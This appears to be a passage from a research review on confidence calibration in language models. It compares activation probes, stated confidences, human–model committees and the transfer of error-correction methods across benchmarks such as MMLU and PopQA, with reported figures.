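*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares a probe's squared error with that of a fitted baseline, but the probe predicts whether a model's answers to physics problems are sensitive to misleading shortcuts, not whether they are right. The squared error was 0.204 for the probe and 0.214 for the baseline, which was fitted to the entropy of the model's output. The difference in AUROC was 0.033, but with only 135 families of problems, the 95% interval ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe may not rank the problems any better. The baseline also had the lower ECE.

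Other studies compare a probe with unrecalibrated stated confidences. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.044 for a probe on an event-forecasting model and 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 were right 44% of the time. Replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 would remove these errors without access to the activations, so the lower ECE doesn't show that the probe had extra information.

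*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) likewise finds that a linear probe is far better calibrated than the stated score. The study then trains the model to state the probe's estimate as its own confidence. This is a form of replacing s with 1 − g, and it lets users benefit without access to the activations.

Studies that report only AUROC have mixed results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether activations help predict if an answer is right, beyond what can be predicted from the solution's length, the probabilities of its words and the question's difficulty. Early in the reasoning, activations added little when the study compared answers to different questions, but they still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Ashuach and colleagues found that the advantage of a model's own activations on disputed factual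 questions grew towards the later layers. They interpret this as a sign that the model is retrieving facts from memory.

A separate judge may know things the model doesn't, but it is useful only if it makes different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared committees of three people with Anthropic's Sonnet on 3,957 questions. The committees were right on 62.5% and Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong, so always picking the right source would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. But the available confidences were not enough to identify those cases. Across 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence signals, the best rule for choosing between person and model averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone.

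People also caught fewer errors when they saw the model's suggestions. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, committees working alone were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for committees that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet. In *Confidence Without Cause*, an untrained language model was also a poor judge, with an AUROC of 0.480, no better than chance.

### Transfer to new tasks

An advantage on one set of questions doesn't carry over automatically to another. Fedorova and colleagues fitted their corrections on each of the four question sets and tested them on the other three. Here are the squared errors for four of the twelve pairs:

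| Fitted on → tested on | True/False score | Rescaled | Topics | Reasoning | Both | Both, fitted on the test's own set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU → MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 | 0.109 |
| MMLU → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 | 0.109 |
| PopQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 | 0.112 |

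Corrections transferred well between the two similar tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, but badly between MMLU, where Qwen3-8B got 83% right, and PopQA, where it got 21% right. Corrections fitted on PopQA lower the model's confidence, which is wrong for MMLU, and the resulting error predictor did worse there than the original self-estimate by 0.036, even with both kinds of group. Every correction fitted on MMLU did worse on PopQA than a constant forecast of 21%, which would score 0.166.

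The reasoning groups transferred better than the topics in all four cases. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that one test's topics may describe another test's questions poorly, while a feature such as whether the reasoning expresses uncertainty means the same thing on every test. Adding the topics to the reasoning groups made transfer worse in eleven of the twelve pairs, although it had helped on the original questions.

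Probes can also be miscalibrated on new tasks. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were on the wrong scale. Fitting a new curve to labelled answers from MATH-500 could correct the scale. The study also reports that neither the probe nor the model trained on its estimates detects wrong answers that the model gives consistently, and a new curve couldn't fix that.

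*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* addresses a different problem, which is that a model makes too few errors to learn from when the only labelled questions are easy. Its method alters the model to make it uncertain on easy questions, trains a probe on the altered model, and applies the probe to the original model on hard questions. The probe therefore has to transfer to both a different model and different questions, and checking whether it does requires labelled answers to hard questions.

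Such a check can require many labels. Yao and colleagues tried to find thresholds that would keep errors at or below 5% with 90% confidence, separately for each language. With 150 labelled requests per language, they succeeded in 30% of attempts on Microsoft's service and 27% on Perplexity's. With 300, they succeeded in 63% and 55%. On gpt-6-luna, 500 labels were enough in only 18% of attempts.
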